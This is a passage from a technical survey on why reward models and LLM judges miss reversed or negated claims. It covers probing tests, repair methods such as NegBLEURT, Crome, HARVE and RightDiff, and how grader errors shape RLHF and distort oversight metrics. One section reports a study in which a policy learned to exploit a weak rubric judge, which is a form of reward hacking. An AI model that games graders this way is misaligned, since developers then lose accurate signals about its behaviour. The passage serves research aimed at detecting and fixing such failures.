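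Ordinary language models seem to develop the two directions at different layers. In the model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that ignores "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, while the direction that works with or without "not" explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more than the first. A probe of a reward model should therefore cover every layer, because a failure at an early layer may only mean that the network hasn't finished processing the sentence.

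With a linear reward head, a tester can find out how much the reward depends on truth without seeing the hidden states:

w · (t_A + t_N) = [R(AT) − R(AF)] + [R(NT) − R(NF)]

Here R is the average reward for each form. If this sum is close to zero, or no larger than the changes caused by harmless paraphrases, three further checks would help find the cause.

| Cause of the small gap | Can a probe detect the "not"? | Can a probe tell true from false? | Does stating the fact in the prompt widen the gap? |
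|---|---|---|---|
| Negation not registered | No | No | No |
| Reversal registered but not scored | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fact missing | Yes | No | Yes |

A grader could also record the "not" without combining it with the rest of the sentence. The answers would then be yes, no and no. Researchers should test the probe on facts it wasn't trained on, so that it can't succeed by memorising that chocolate is bad for dogs.

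Even if a probe can distinguish true from false, that doesn't show that the information affects the reward. One way to check is to replace part of the reward model's internal state for the reversed answer with the matching part for the original and see whether the reward rises. Nadaf's results show why this test is needed. In one Skywork example, the last few layers appeared to contribute most to the reward, but replacing the output of the first layers changed it far more.

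No published study appears to have made these measurements on a reward model. Mukherjee and Sitaram probed graders without using reversed pairs, and the studies of truth directions used negated statements but didn't probe graders. The measurements would need little computing time. Nadaf reports that following a pair of answers through the Skywork model's layers takes about five seconds on one processor, so 1,000 reversed pairs would take less than an hour and a half.

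## Attempts to make graders notice reversals

Attempts to repair graders provide indirect evidence about why they miss reversals. If changing only a reward model's last layer fixes a failure, the earlier layers must already have represented the difference between the original answer and the reversed one. If a short round of training on new examples fixes it, the old training data probably did too little to train the model to use that difference. A repair is more informative when the improvement carries over to kinds of edit that weren't in the training data.

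### Retraining a text metric on negated sentences

One of the early attempts to fix this problem focused on BLEURT, an automatic metric that uses BERT, an early language model, to score a text against a reference, usually between 0 and 1. BLEURT often barely lowers its score when a negation reverses the meaning. In one example, a sentence that paraphrased and negated the reference still scored 0.67.

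To make graders notice negation, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs. Half the pairs contain a sentence and its negation, labelled 0, and the rest contain a sentence and a paraphrase, labelled 1. The researchers wrote a program that adds or removes negations, turning "I will be there" into "I won't be there", but it produced only about 12% of the negated sentences. Most came from an existing collection of Wikipedia claims and their refutations, which often negate the claim or replace a word with its antonym.

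The researchers added 9,264 machine translations with human scores so that the metric would still detect other errors. They trained a very small version of BLEURT for 500 steps to produce NegBLEURT. They also retrained MPNet, a model that turns sentences into vectors. The table shows how much each metric penalized errors planted in translations, with higher numbers meaning larger penalties.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | Retrained MPNet |
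|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The MPNet columns give a strict before-and-after comparison, and they show a large gain on negation and a loss on wrong names. The first two columns compare different models, because the researchers retrained a small version of BLEURT rather than BLEURT-20.

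The improvement on antonyms probably came from training on antonyms, which the Wikipedia refutations contain, rather than from training on "not". Anschütz and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learned more than to look for "not". But when the researchers left the refutations out of the training data, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation fell to 0.35 and its sensitivity to antonyms to 0.10, about the same as BLEURT-20's. Leaving out the program's negations lowered sensitivity to negation only to 0.82, though this removed about a seventh as many pairs as leaving out the refutations.

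A tiny model learned to penalise negation after 500 steps, which suggests that the original training signal was the main problem. But NegBLEURT always has a reference and only needs to detect whether the text contradicts it. A reward model scoring the chocolate answer has no reference, so the same training might not be enough.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Some methods train a reward model on edits that preserve meaning, on the theory that making the model less sensitive to wording will make it more sensitive to content.

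Shen and colleagues tried to make graders notice reversals with ConvexDA, a method that rewords the training data. For each preference pair, a program makes five versions of the answers by replacing words with synonyms. A second model turns each version into a vector, which the researchers reduce to a point on a plane. They pick a version at a corner of the shape that encloses the points, which favours unusual wording. This version replaces the original in training, so the training set stays the same size.

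They combined ConvexDA with RewardFusion, which changes how the finished model scores an answer. RewardFusion finds training examples whose similarity to the new prompt and answer is above 0.95 and averages their rewards with the new one:

fused reward = Σ sᵢRᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of each example, including the new one, and sᵢ is its similarity to the new one.

On Contrast Instructions, ConvexDA and RewardFusion together raised response consistency from 53.6% to 57.3% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 54.1%. Alone, ConvexDA reached 56.5% on response consistency and RewardFusion reached 55.6%. The benchmark's pairs weren't in the training data, so the gains carried over to unseen pairs, but the model still scored far below people.

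RewardFusion could make reversals harder to detect. Suppose the correct chocolate answer is in the training data with a reward of 3, and the model gives the reversed answer a reward of 1. If the similarity between them is 0.98, the reversed answer's fused reward is (1 × 1 + 0.98 × 3) / 1.98, or about 2. The correct answer keeps its reward of 3, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to about 1. Contrast Instructions wouldn't reveal this problem, because its paired prompts have a similarity of at most 0.9.

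Wu and colleagues used a more direct method, training a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the accuracy the model lost when they altered the inputs in RewardBench's harder chat pairs. The training also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. Outputs selected by the model, or produced by training with it, won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained with a standard reward model.

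Training a grader to score paraphrases alike could make it less sensitive to reversals if it treats reversals as paraphrases. An answer often shares more words with its reversal than with a paraphrase, so a penalty on score differences between similar texts might shrink the difference between an answer and its reversal. Faulty paraphrases add to the risk. Wu and colleagues had models write the paraphrases and checked a small number by hand. If a paraphrase dropped a "not", the training would directly reward the grader for ignoring a reversal.

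Their benchmark can't show whether this happened, because all its changes are meant to leave the correct ranking the same. A tester would have to measure both invariance and sensitivity on the same model before and after training.

### Teaching a reward model what to notice

Other methods add training pairs in which one answer is worse in a specific way. An earlier method, RRM (2024), added comparisons with answers taken from other questions. These make a reward model less likely to give long or tidy answers high scores regardless of the question, but they don't train it to detect small errors.

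In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds two kinds of answer pairs to a reward model's training data. To make one kind, called causal pairs, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible. Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version. The pairs are called causal because a change in that quality should cause the score to change.

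A neutral pair is two answers placed under an unrelated question and labeled as tied. For example, the two chocolate answers might appear under a question about filing a tax return. Neither helps with taxes, so any difference between their scores must come from something irrelevant. Under the original question, the two answers would form a causal pair, and the correct one should score higher.

With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the losses are

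causal pair: −log σ(Δ)

neutral pair: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The causal loss keeps falling as the better answer's score lead, Δ, grows, while the neutral loss is smallest when the two answers score the same (Δ = 0). The researchers kept only new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy, in percent, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that score one answer at a time.

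| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Harder chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from the safety pairs, where the two answers often differ in whether they refuse. Crome did worse than RRM on the harder chat pairs, which include many answers that look good but miss the point of the question.

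Srivastava and colleagues tested invariance on their own reconstruction of reWordBench. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations, none of which it had trained on. Crome's accuracy still fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to the altered pairs, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead on the altered pairs came from already being more accurate on the unaltered ones.

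They also trained a version with only causal pairs, and every version with neutral pairs did better on average, on both the ordinary benchmark and the altered one. This suggests that teaching a model what to ignore doesn't have to reduce its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The result doesn't show whether that holds for reversals, because RewardBench accuracy is a broad measure and few of the benchmark's pairs differ by a single negation.

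The kind of bad answer in the training data also affects a reward model's accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models that grade answers about images. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on altered answers about the same image improved its accuracy on a separate benchmark, while training on answers about different images lowered its accuracy below that of the untrained model. An unrelated answer is so easy to reject that the model may learn very little from it.

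In the same study, training only a small scoring layer on automatically collected bad answers worked as well as retraining the whole model. The scoring layer worked best when its input came from an earlier part of the network instead of the last layer. Both findings suggest that the underlying model already represented many of the relevant differences. High accuracy on data like the training data is poor evidence that a repair generalises. In one experiment, all 540 combinations of settings reached at least 99.5% accuracy on such data, and choosing among them made almost no difference on the outside benchmark.

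### When edited training data does harm

Adding edited examples can also make a model worse. Joshi and He (2021) proved this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* for a simple model that predicts a label from features. Some features are real signs of the label, and others only happen to match it in the training data.

Suppose people reverse the label of every example by editing only one feature that really affects the label. Each original and its edited copy then have opposite labels but match on every other feature. Those other features no longer predict the label, so a model trained on both versions gives them no weight. This is useful for misleading features such as length, but it also removes the weight on any real feature that nobody edited.

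Let a be the share of the real signal that the edited features carry, from 0 to 1, and let the real and misleading signals be equally strong. The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses only the real features. On new data where the misleading features no longer help, working through the definitions gives

error without edited data = 1/6

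error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the edits cover all the real features, a is 1 and the error falls to 0. If they cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.3, nearly twice what it would be without any edited data. The two errors are equal at a = 0.5. (The paper puts this threshold at about 0.77, which doesn't match its own definitions, but its conclusion that incomplete edits can do harm still holds.)

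The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples with pairs that differed by a negation. The table shows percentage accuracy on several kinds of edited question.

| Edit in the test question | Ordinary training | Trained on negation edits | Trained on word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 62.6 | 72.9 | 64.3 |
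| Replaced words | 65.8 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Replaced phrases | 69.0 | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| Changed quantity | 61.0 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| Inserted words | 57.1 | 65.4 | 66.8 |

Training on negation edits improved accuracy on negation by 10 points and on insertions by 8. It did not help with replaced words or phrases, where accuracy fell slightly but within the variation between training runs. Training on replaced words carried over better to other kinds of edit, though it hardly helped with negation. A developer who wants a grader to notice both "not safe" and "dangerous" should therefore train it on both negations and replaced words.

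#### A reward model trained only on inserted "not"

The proof concerns a model that labels one example at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to reward models, which learn from the difference between two answers. If the answers differ only by a "not", their other features cancel, so in a simple linear model, training on the pair doesn't change the weights on those features. Such pairs don't teach the model about antonyms or swapped roles, but they don't directly teach it to ignore them either.

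The larger danger is that the model will learn to penalise the word "not". If every bad answer in the new data comes from inserting "not" into a good one, the model can get all these pairs right by taking 2 points off any answer that contains "not". Suppose it also gives 1 point for being correct. Then "Dogs should not eat chocolate" gets 1 − 2 = −1 and "Dogs should eat chocolate" gets 0, so the new data would have taught the model to prefer the dangerous advice.

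Joshi and He found a similar effect in models that decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In the edited training data, sentences with a negation word were contradictions even more often than in the ordinary data. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy on test sentences that had a negation but did not contradict the first sentence, from 57.5% to 49.6% in one set and from 63.3% to 55.7% in another.

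As in a test of negation, the new pairs should therefore include as many edits that remove a "not" from true statements as edits that add one. They should also include antonyms and swapped roles. In another of Joshi and He's experiments, models generalised better as the training set included more kinds of edit, even at the same size.

### Editing only the reward head

HARVE, the method that Liu, Bo and colleagues tested on RewardHackBench, needs no further training. Because it changes only the reward head's weights w, it is a useful test of whether a model represents a difference but scores it wrongly.

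The method has four steps:

1. Find the three or four legal categories in which the reward model does worst on the training pairs. In each category, keep only the "fooled" pairs, in which the model scores the faulty answer higher.
2. For each fooled pair, subtract the good answer's hidden state from the faulty answer's. Average these differences within a category and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction v for each category.
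3. Build a projection P, which picks out the part of any vector that lies along these directions or a combination of them.
4. Subtract that part from the reward head, multiplied by a strength α: w_new = w − αPw.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model's hidden state has two numbers, one for how confident an answer sounds and one for how well its confidence fits the evidence, and that the reward head weights them by w = (2, 0.5). If removing the hedges from an answer changes its hidden state by (3, −4), the model scores the overconfident version 2 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 4 points higher.

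The direction of the change is v = (0.6, −0.8), and the component of w along v has size 0.8. With α = 1, the new head is (1.52, 1.14), and removing the hedges leaves the reward unchanged. With α = 1.25, the new head is (1.4, 1.3), and the original answer scores 1 point higher than the edited one. Changing α does not affect the hidden states.

The values of α, chosen for each model using a separate set of pairs, ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. All are above 1, so the edited heads penalise the directions they used to reward.

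#### Gains and losses

In the categories used for the edit, HARVE added an average of 21.1 percentage points to the share of pairs in which a model preferred the good answer. That was 13.7 points more than the better of two attempts to fine-tune the models on the same pairs mixed with ordinary preferences. The fine-tuning used fewer than 1,000 pairs and left the reward head unchanged, so it doesn't show the most that training could achieve.

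The table averages the results for the eight reward models over the five broad categories in the benchmark.

| Category | Before | After | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or empty authority | 75.1% | 83.7% | −2.0 to +24.2 |
| Broken reasoning, including reversed burdens | 79.5% | 89.5% | +4.3 to +15.7 |
| Flattery and caution, including removed hedges | 76.8% | 90.2% | +6.2 to +24.8 |
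| Answers to a different question | 66.8% | 72.5% | −3.1 to +18.1 |
| Style over substance | 79.8% | 78.7% | −4.7 to +2.1 |

HARVE never used pairs from the last two categories, so those categories tested whether the gains carried over. Results improved for answers to a different question but worsened slightly for style over substance, which includes confident factual errors and other subtle mistakes. The paper says performance outside the target categories rose for all eight models, but its results show small falls for three of them.

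The edit targeted removed hedges in every model. The paper gives no separate score for them after the edit, but a minimum can be calculated from the category totals. Before the edit, GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the hedged answer in only 21.4% of the removed-hedge pairs. Its score for the whole category of 210 pairs then rose to 89.5%, which is possible only if it now prefers the hedged answer in at least 68.6% of the removed-hedge pairs.

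This is good evidence that the final hidden state already contained the information needed to tell hedged answers from overconfident ones, and that the reward head used that information poorly. It is much weaker evidence about reversals. Six of the eight models already had perfect scores on reversed burdens, so that category was never a target.

The models also improved by an average of 5.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, but one model accounts for about half of the total gain. Some individual scores fell, including GRM-Llama-3.2's maths score, which dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%. A new bias against elaborate answers would also raise Hard scores. It would lower scores on the Easy pairs, but Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't test those.

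Style explains only part of the effect. Removing a direction for general style made almost no difference on average in the target categories. Removing the rest of each faulty direction added 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction added 16.7. The researchers conclude that style and the specific fault interact.

A developer could use the method for reversals after collecting enough pairs that fooled the grader. As with training data, half the edits should add a "not" and half should remove one, so that differences due to the word itself largely cancel in the average. The remaining direction would more closely represent falsehood.

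### Training a judge to find the right difference

HARVE works only on reward models with a reward head that the developer can change. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. The paper's premise is that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, and that training on verdicts alone encourages this.

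The model works through four stages in a single response. It first lists the differences between the answers, quoting the relevant words and marking each difference as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into a short rubric, compares the answers on each criterion, and weighs the results. For the chocolate answers, the material difference would be that one permits chocolate and the other forbids it, so the rubric might require that the advice be safe for dogs.

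The researchers made training examples by having a much larger model carry out the four stages separately. When it wrote the rubric, they gave it only the list of differences, not the answers themselves, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a preference for one answer. They discarded examples with the wrong verdict or inaccurate quotations, then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

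They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs, with the reward

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_align measures how many of the reference reasons the judge found. If the judge matches two of four reference reasons, with match scores of 0.9 and 0.7, R_align is (0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.4. Another model does the matching. It counts each claim towards at most one reason and ignores claims beyond a set number, so the judge can't raise its score by writing a vague claim or a very long list.

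The table compares three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct but had the wrong reasons.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Examples, then reward for the verdict | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Examples, then reward for verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

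Rewarding only the verdict improved the score on the easier benchmark but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often has the more appealing style. Training this way also nearly doubled the rate of correct verdicts with bad reasons. This supports the view that reward models miss small errors partly because their training doesn't depend on why an answer is better.

On RM-Bench, the full model scored 73.1% on chat, 75.9% on maths, 63.2% on code and 92.4% on safety. Code was its weakest domain even though RightDiff's training data included programs with planted bugs. Its overall score was higher than GPT-4o's, but the study didn't include any commercial judge from after 2024. A policy trained with RightDiff's verdicts won 56.4% of comparisons with an old version of GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts, while a policy trained with a Skywork reward model won 55.1%.

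The measure of bad reasons favored RightDiff over models that might give equally good reasons in another form, because language models wrote the reference reasons and RightDiff was trained on references of the same kind. None of the tests consisted only of reversals. RightDiff should be well suited to reversals, since the reversed claim would be one of the few differences to list, but it would still have to identify which claim is true.

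### What a user can change without training

People using a judge that is already trained can often give it a reference answer. In the FBI test, GPT-4-Turbo no longer missed any negated facts when it had a reference, though it also penalised more harmless edits. References may be especially useful because judges tend to score generously without them. Girrbach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the worse answer in ordinary pairs.

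Showing two answers side by side can also help. In FBI, it cut the share of negated facts that GPT-4-Turbo missed from 57% to 40% when the prompts didn't ask for an explanation. When they did, it raised that share, largely because the verdicts depended on the order of the answers. A verdict that changes with the order is a reason to check the answers.

None of the studies described so far measures the effect of asking a judge to list the differences between answers before choosing. Chen, Huang and colleagues came closest when they prompted a model to use RightDiff's format without training it. The model chose the answer people preferred in 68.2% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for the trained model. They didn't test the same untrained model with an ordinary prompt, so the request could have helped, made no difference or done harm. In 27.6% of cases, the prompted model gave a correct verdict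 but incorrect reasons.

Changing the judge model may matter more than changing the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 combinations of model, prompt and other settings on a test of whether answers are accurate. They scored between 92.7% and 98.3%, and the choice of model caused most of the variation. Using less reasoning didn't lower accuracy. On ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. On nearly correct answers, some judges erred only by accepting wrong ones, and others only by rejecting right ones. For a user worried about reversals, it therefore makes sense to test several models on a few dozen reversed and paraphrased answers from their own work before spending much time on the prompt.

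## What missed reversals do to RLHF and automated oversight

Developers act on a grader's scores, so a missed reversal affects more than one answer. The scores determine which answers a policy learns to give more often during training and how often a system appears to break a rule during oversight. We can work out the effect on training from RLHF's objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

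### From a reward gap to the odds of a reversal

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the policy π that maximises this quantity for a single prompt x, with π₀ as the starting model and β as the price of drifting from it. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, which introduces a constant λ. At the best policy, every answer y satisfies

r(x, y) − β [log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + 1] − λ = 0

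Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same formula for tasks such as maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If we divide the probability of an answer by the probability of its reversal, Z(x) cancels:

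odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

Suppose the starting policy gives the correct chocolate answer nine times as often as the reversed one, and β is 0.1. The table shows the odds after training for four reward gaps.

| Reward gap | Odds are multiplied by | Correct to reversed, after training | Reversed share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | about 1,300 to 1 | 0.07% |
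| 0.05 | 1.65 | about 15 to 1 | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| −0.1 | 0.37 | about 3 to 1 | 23% |

A grader that scores the two answers equally leaves their odds unchanged, so it doesn't correct the reversals the policy already produces. A grader that scores the reversed answer higher makes the policy produce it more often. This could happen because the reversed answer has a tidier layout or sounds more confident, as with the reward model that usually preferred answers stripped of their hedges. Even a slight preference can have this effect. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of −0.1 predicts that people would choose the reversed answer only 52.5% of the time, but it more than doubles that answer's share of the policy's output. At a gap of about −0.22, the policy would give the two answers equally often.

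A grader that scores a correct answer and its reversal equally can still make reversals more common. Suppose the starting policy gives the correct answer 9% of the time, the reversed one 1% and a vague one 90%. If the grader scores both specific answers 0.3 higher than the vague one, training raises the correct answer to 62% and the reversed one to 7%. The correct answer is still about nine times as likely as the reversed one, but a user is now seven times as likely as before to get the dangerous, reversed answer.

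The effect depends on the gap divided by β, so a weaker penalty for drifting magnifies a grader's preference, whether it favours the truth or the reversal. With β at 0.01, a gap of −0.1 would turn odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the truth into about 2,400 to 1 against it. These are the odds after unlimited training. Real training stops earlier, and a change learned on one prompt also affects the answers to others, so the formula gives only the direction and rough strength of the pressure.

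### Random errors and systematic ones

Many graders return only "correct" or "incorrect". If such a grader rejects a share FN of right answers and accepts a share FP of wrong ones, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − FN − FP

J, which statisticians call the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is negative, training moves the policy towards wrong answers.

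Training can tolerate a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the grader's verdicts at random and scored the policies with unit tests. The best score during training was 0.892 when the grader accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, and 0.895 when those rates were 30% and 40%. When both rates were 50%, where J is 0, the best score was 0.781, which probably reflects what the policy could already do. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little, but the policies clearly learned from a very noisy grader.

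*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that J describes the training signal if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Missed reversals don't meet this condition, because they are mistakes on one type of wrong answer. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers, 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of reversed ones, and that 5 in every 100 wrong answers are reversals. It then accepts 6.4% of wrong answers overall, and J is about 0.84, which looks healthy even though J for reversals alone is 0.

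If training removes 99% of the ordinary errors and leaves the reversals, reversals will make up 84% of the remaining wrong answers. The same grader will then accept 76% of wrong answers and its J will fall to 0.14, which a developer who tested it only before training would not expect.

### A policy trained with a better reward model

Shen and colleagues tested whether a reward model better at telling close cases apart also produces a better policy. They trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model tuned on pairs in the Contrast Instructions format. This tuning was separate from the repairs in the previous section. Both policies and both reward models started from LLaMA-7B and trained on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

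People compared the two policies' answers to 500 new questions. They preferred the answer from the policy trained with the contrast-tuned reward model in 42.2% of comparisons, preferred the other policy's answer in 31.1%, and were unsure in the rest.

| Rating | Ordinary reward model | Contrast-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
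| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Usefulness improved by a statistically significant amount, but factuality hardly changed. If the answers had contained fewer reversed claims, factuality should have improved most. But the scale was coarse, since "partial" and "unsure" both counted as 50%, and the raters did little checking online. An average near 50% could mean that half the answers were true or that the raters often couldn't tell.

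One of the paper's examples does contain a natural contradiction. A user asks whether it is acceptable to say "a lemonade". The policy trained with the ordinary reward model answers that "lemonade" is uncountable and can't refer to a single glass, but then recommends a sentence that asks for "a lemonade". The other policy answers that the word is usually uncountable but people do say "a lemonade".

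The experiment supports the claim that a better reward model can lead to a more useful policy. It is weak evidence about reversals, because the contrast pairs have different questions and mostly different answers. Tuning on them taught the reward model to match an answer to its question. There was also only one training run for each reward model, with a small model from 2023, and another run might have given a different margin.

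Contrast tuning greatly improved the reward models' scores on Contrast Instructions but left their accuracy on ordinary preference pairs about the same. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen no reason to choose the contrast-tuned reward model, even though it produced the better policy.

### Training against a rubric

Many developers now train policies with an AI judge and a rubric. The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or unmet, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite technical reports that describe rubric criteria in the training of two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

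Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study how this goes wrong in the most detail, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades weren't used in training.

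Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel models / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the share of the policy's newly credited answers that the panel judged wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge.

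During training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. A test before training would have shown a smaller gap. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge wrongly passed roughly two to four times as many checks as the strong one (10.3% versus 4.8% in medicine, and 19.8% versus 5.5% in science). The two comparisons define errors slightly differently, but they suggest that training steers the policy toward answers that exploit a judge's weaknesses.

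HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, supports the panel's assessment. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

Some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's own mistakes, however, because the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did. The rise under the weak judge is probably too large for such mistakes to explain. Each setting had only one training run.

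#### Are any of these errors reversals?

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 incorrect credits. They found three broad kinds of error, in nearly equal numbers:

| Kind of error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Passed an answer that met only part of a criterion |
| Implicit content | 34.6% | Gave credit for something the answer never stated |
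| Imprecise checking | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea, or the right topic, in place of the required claim |

None of these is defined as a reversal, and none of the published examples describes an answer that means the opposite of what the criterion requires. The mix hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. So there is no sign that the policy learned to earn credit with reversals.

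The method could easily have hidden missed reversals, though. The model that described each failure had to leave out all medical and scientific content, so a missed reversal would probably be classified as imprecise checking. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that swapped the two would cover the right topic and use all the right terms. If the judge passed it, the failure would look like the many others in which the judge checked only the topic, which make up 21.1% of all errors.

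Criteria that require a specific claim like this one carry 49.4% of the rubrics' weight, so missed reversals could affect a large part of the reward. Shan and Shao describe a related form of exploitation, in which a policy repeats a rubric's keywords without meeting its criteria.

A grader can also miss a false claim because no criterion in the rubric covers it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 3.6% was for whether its claims were true. Even with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubrics, the panel's average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7.

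The policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims of every kind, including false ones, so this fall doesn't mean that the policy had begun to reverse facts. But under these rubrics, a long answer could meet every criterion about the dangers of chocolate and lose no points for adding that white chocolate is good for puppies.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They let the policy see the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own score kept rising until almost the end, so it gave no reason to stop. A developer could use the difference to judge when training has stopped helping, but not to identify which claims are false.

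### How missed reversals distort a measured rate

A developer who monitors a deployed system often wants one number, such as the share of answers that break a safety rule. If the true rate is p, the judge catches a share s of the violations, and it wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable answers, then

measured rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f

Suppose 2% of answers break the rule, often through a small reversal such as telling an owner to keep a poisoned dog indoors instead of calling a vet. The judge catches half of the violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are violations. The judge catches 100 of them and also flags 98 acceptable answers, so it reports a violation rate of 1.98%. This is very close to the true rate, even though the judge missed half of the violations and almost half of its flags are wrong.

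The two rates agree only by coincidence, and they diverge when the true rate changes. If violations doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise only to 2.96%. If violations fell to zero, it would still be 1%, all of it false alarms. The measured rate moves by only s − f, or 0.49 points, for every point of change in the true rate. This difference is J, which also sets the strength of the training signal.

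If s and f are known, a developer can correct the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

But s must be measured on violations like the ones the system produces. If the developer had measured s on blatant violations and the judge had caught 90% of them, the formula would turn 1.98% into 1.1%, about half the true rate.

The problem is worse if developers train the system with the same judge. Suppose training removes the 100 violations that the judge catches and leaves the 100 that it misses. The true rate is then 1%, and the judge's reported rate of 0.99% again looks right, but all 99 of its flags are false alarms. People who reviewed only the flagged answers would find no violations and might conclude that the system no longer breaks the rule.

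Reviewing some of the answers the judge passed would reveal the problem. In the first example, about 1% of those answers are violations, so a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

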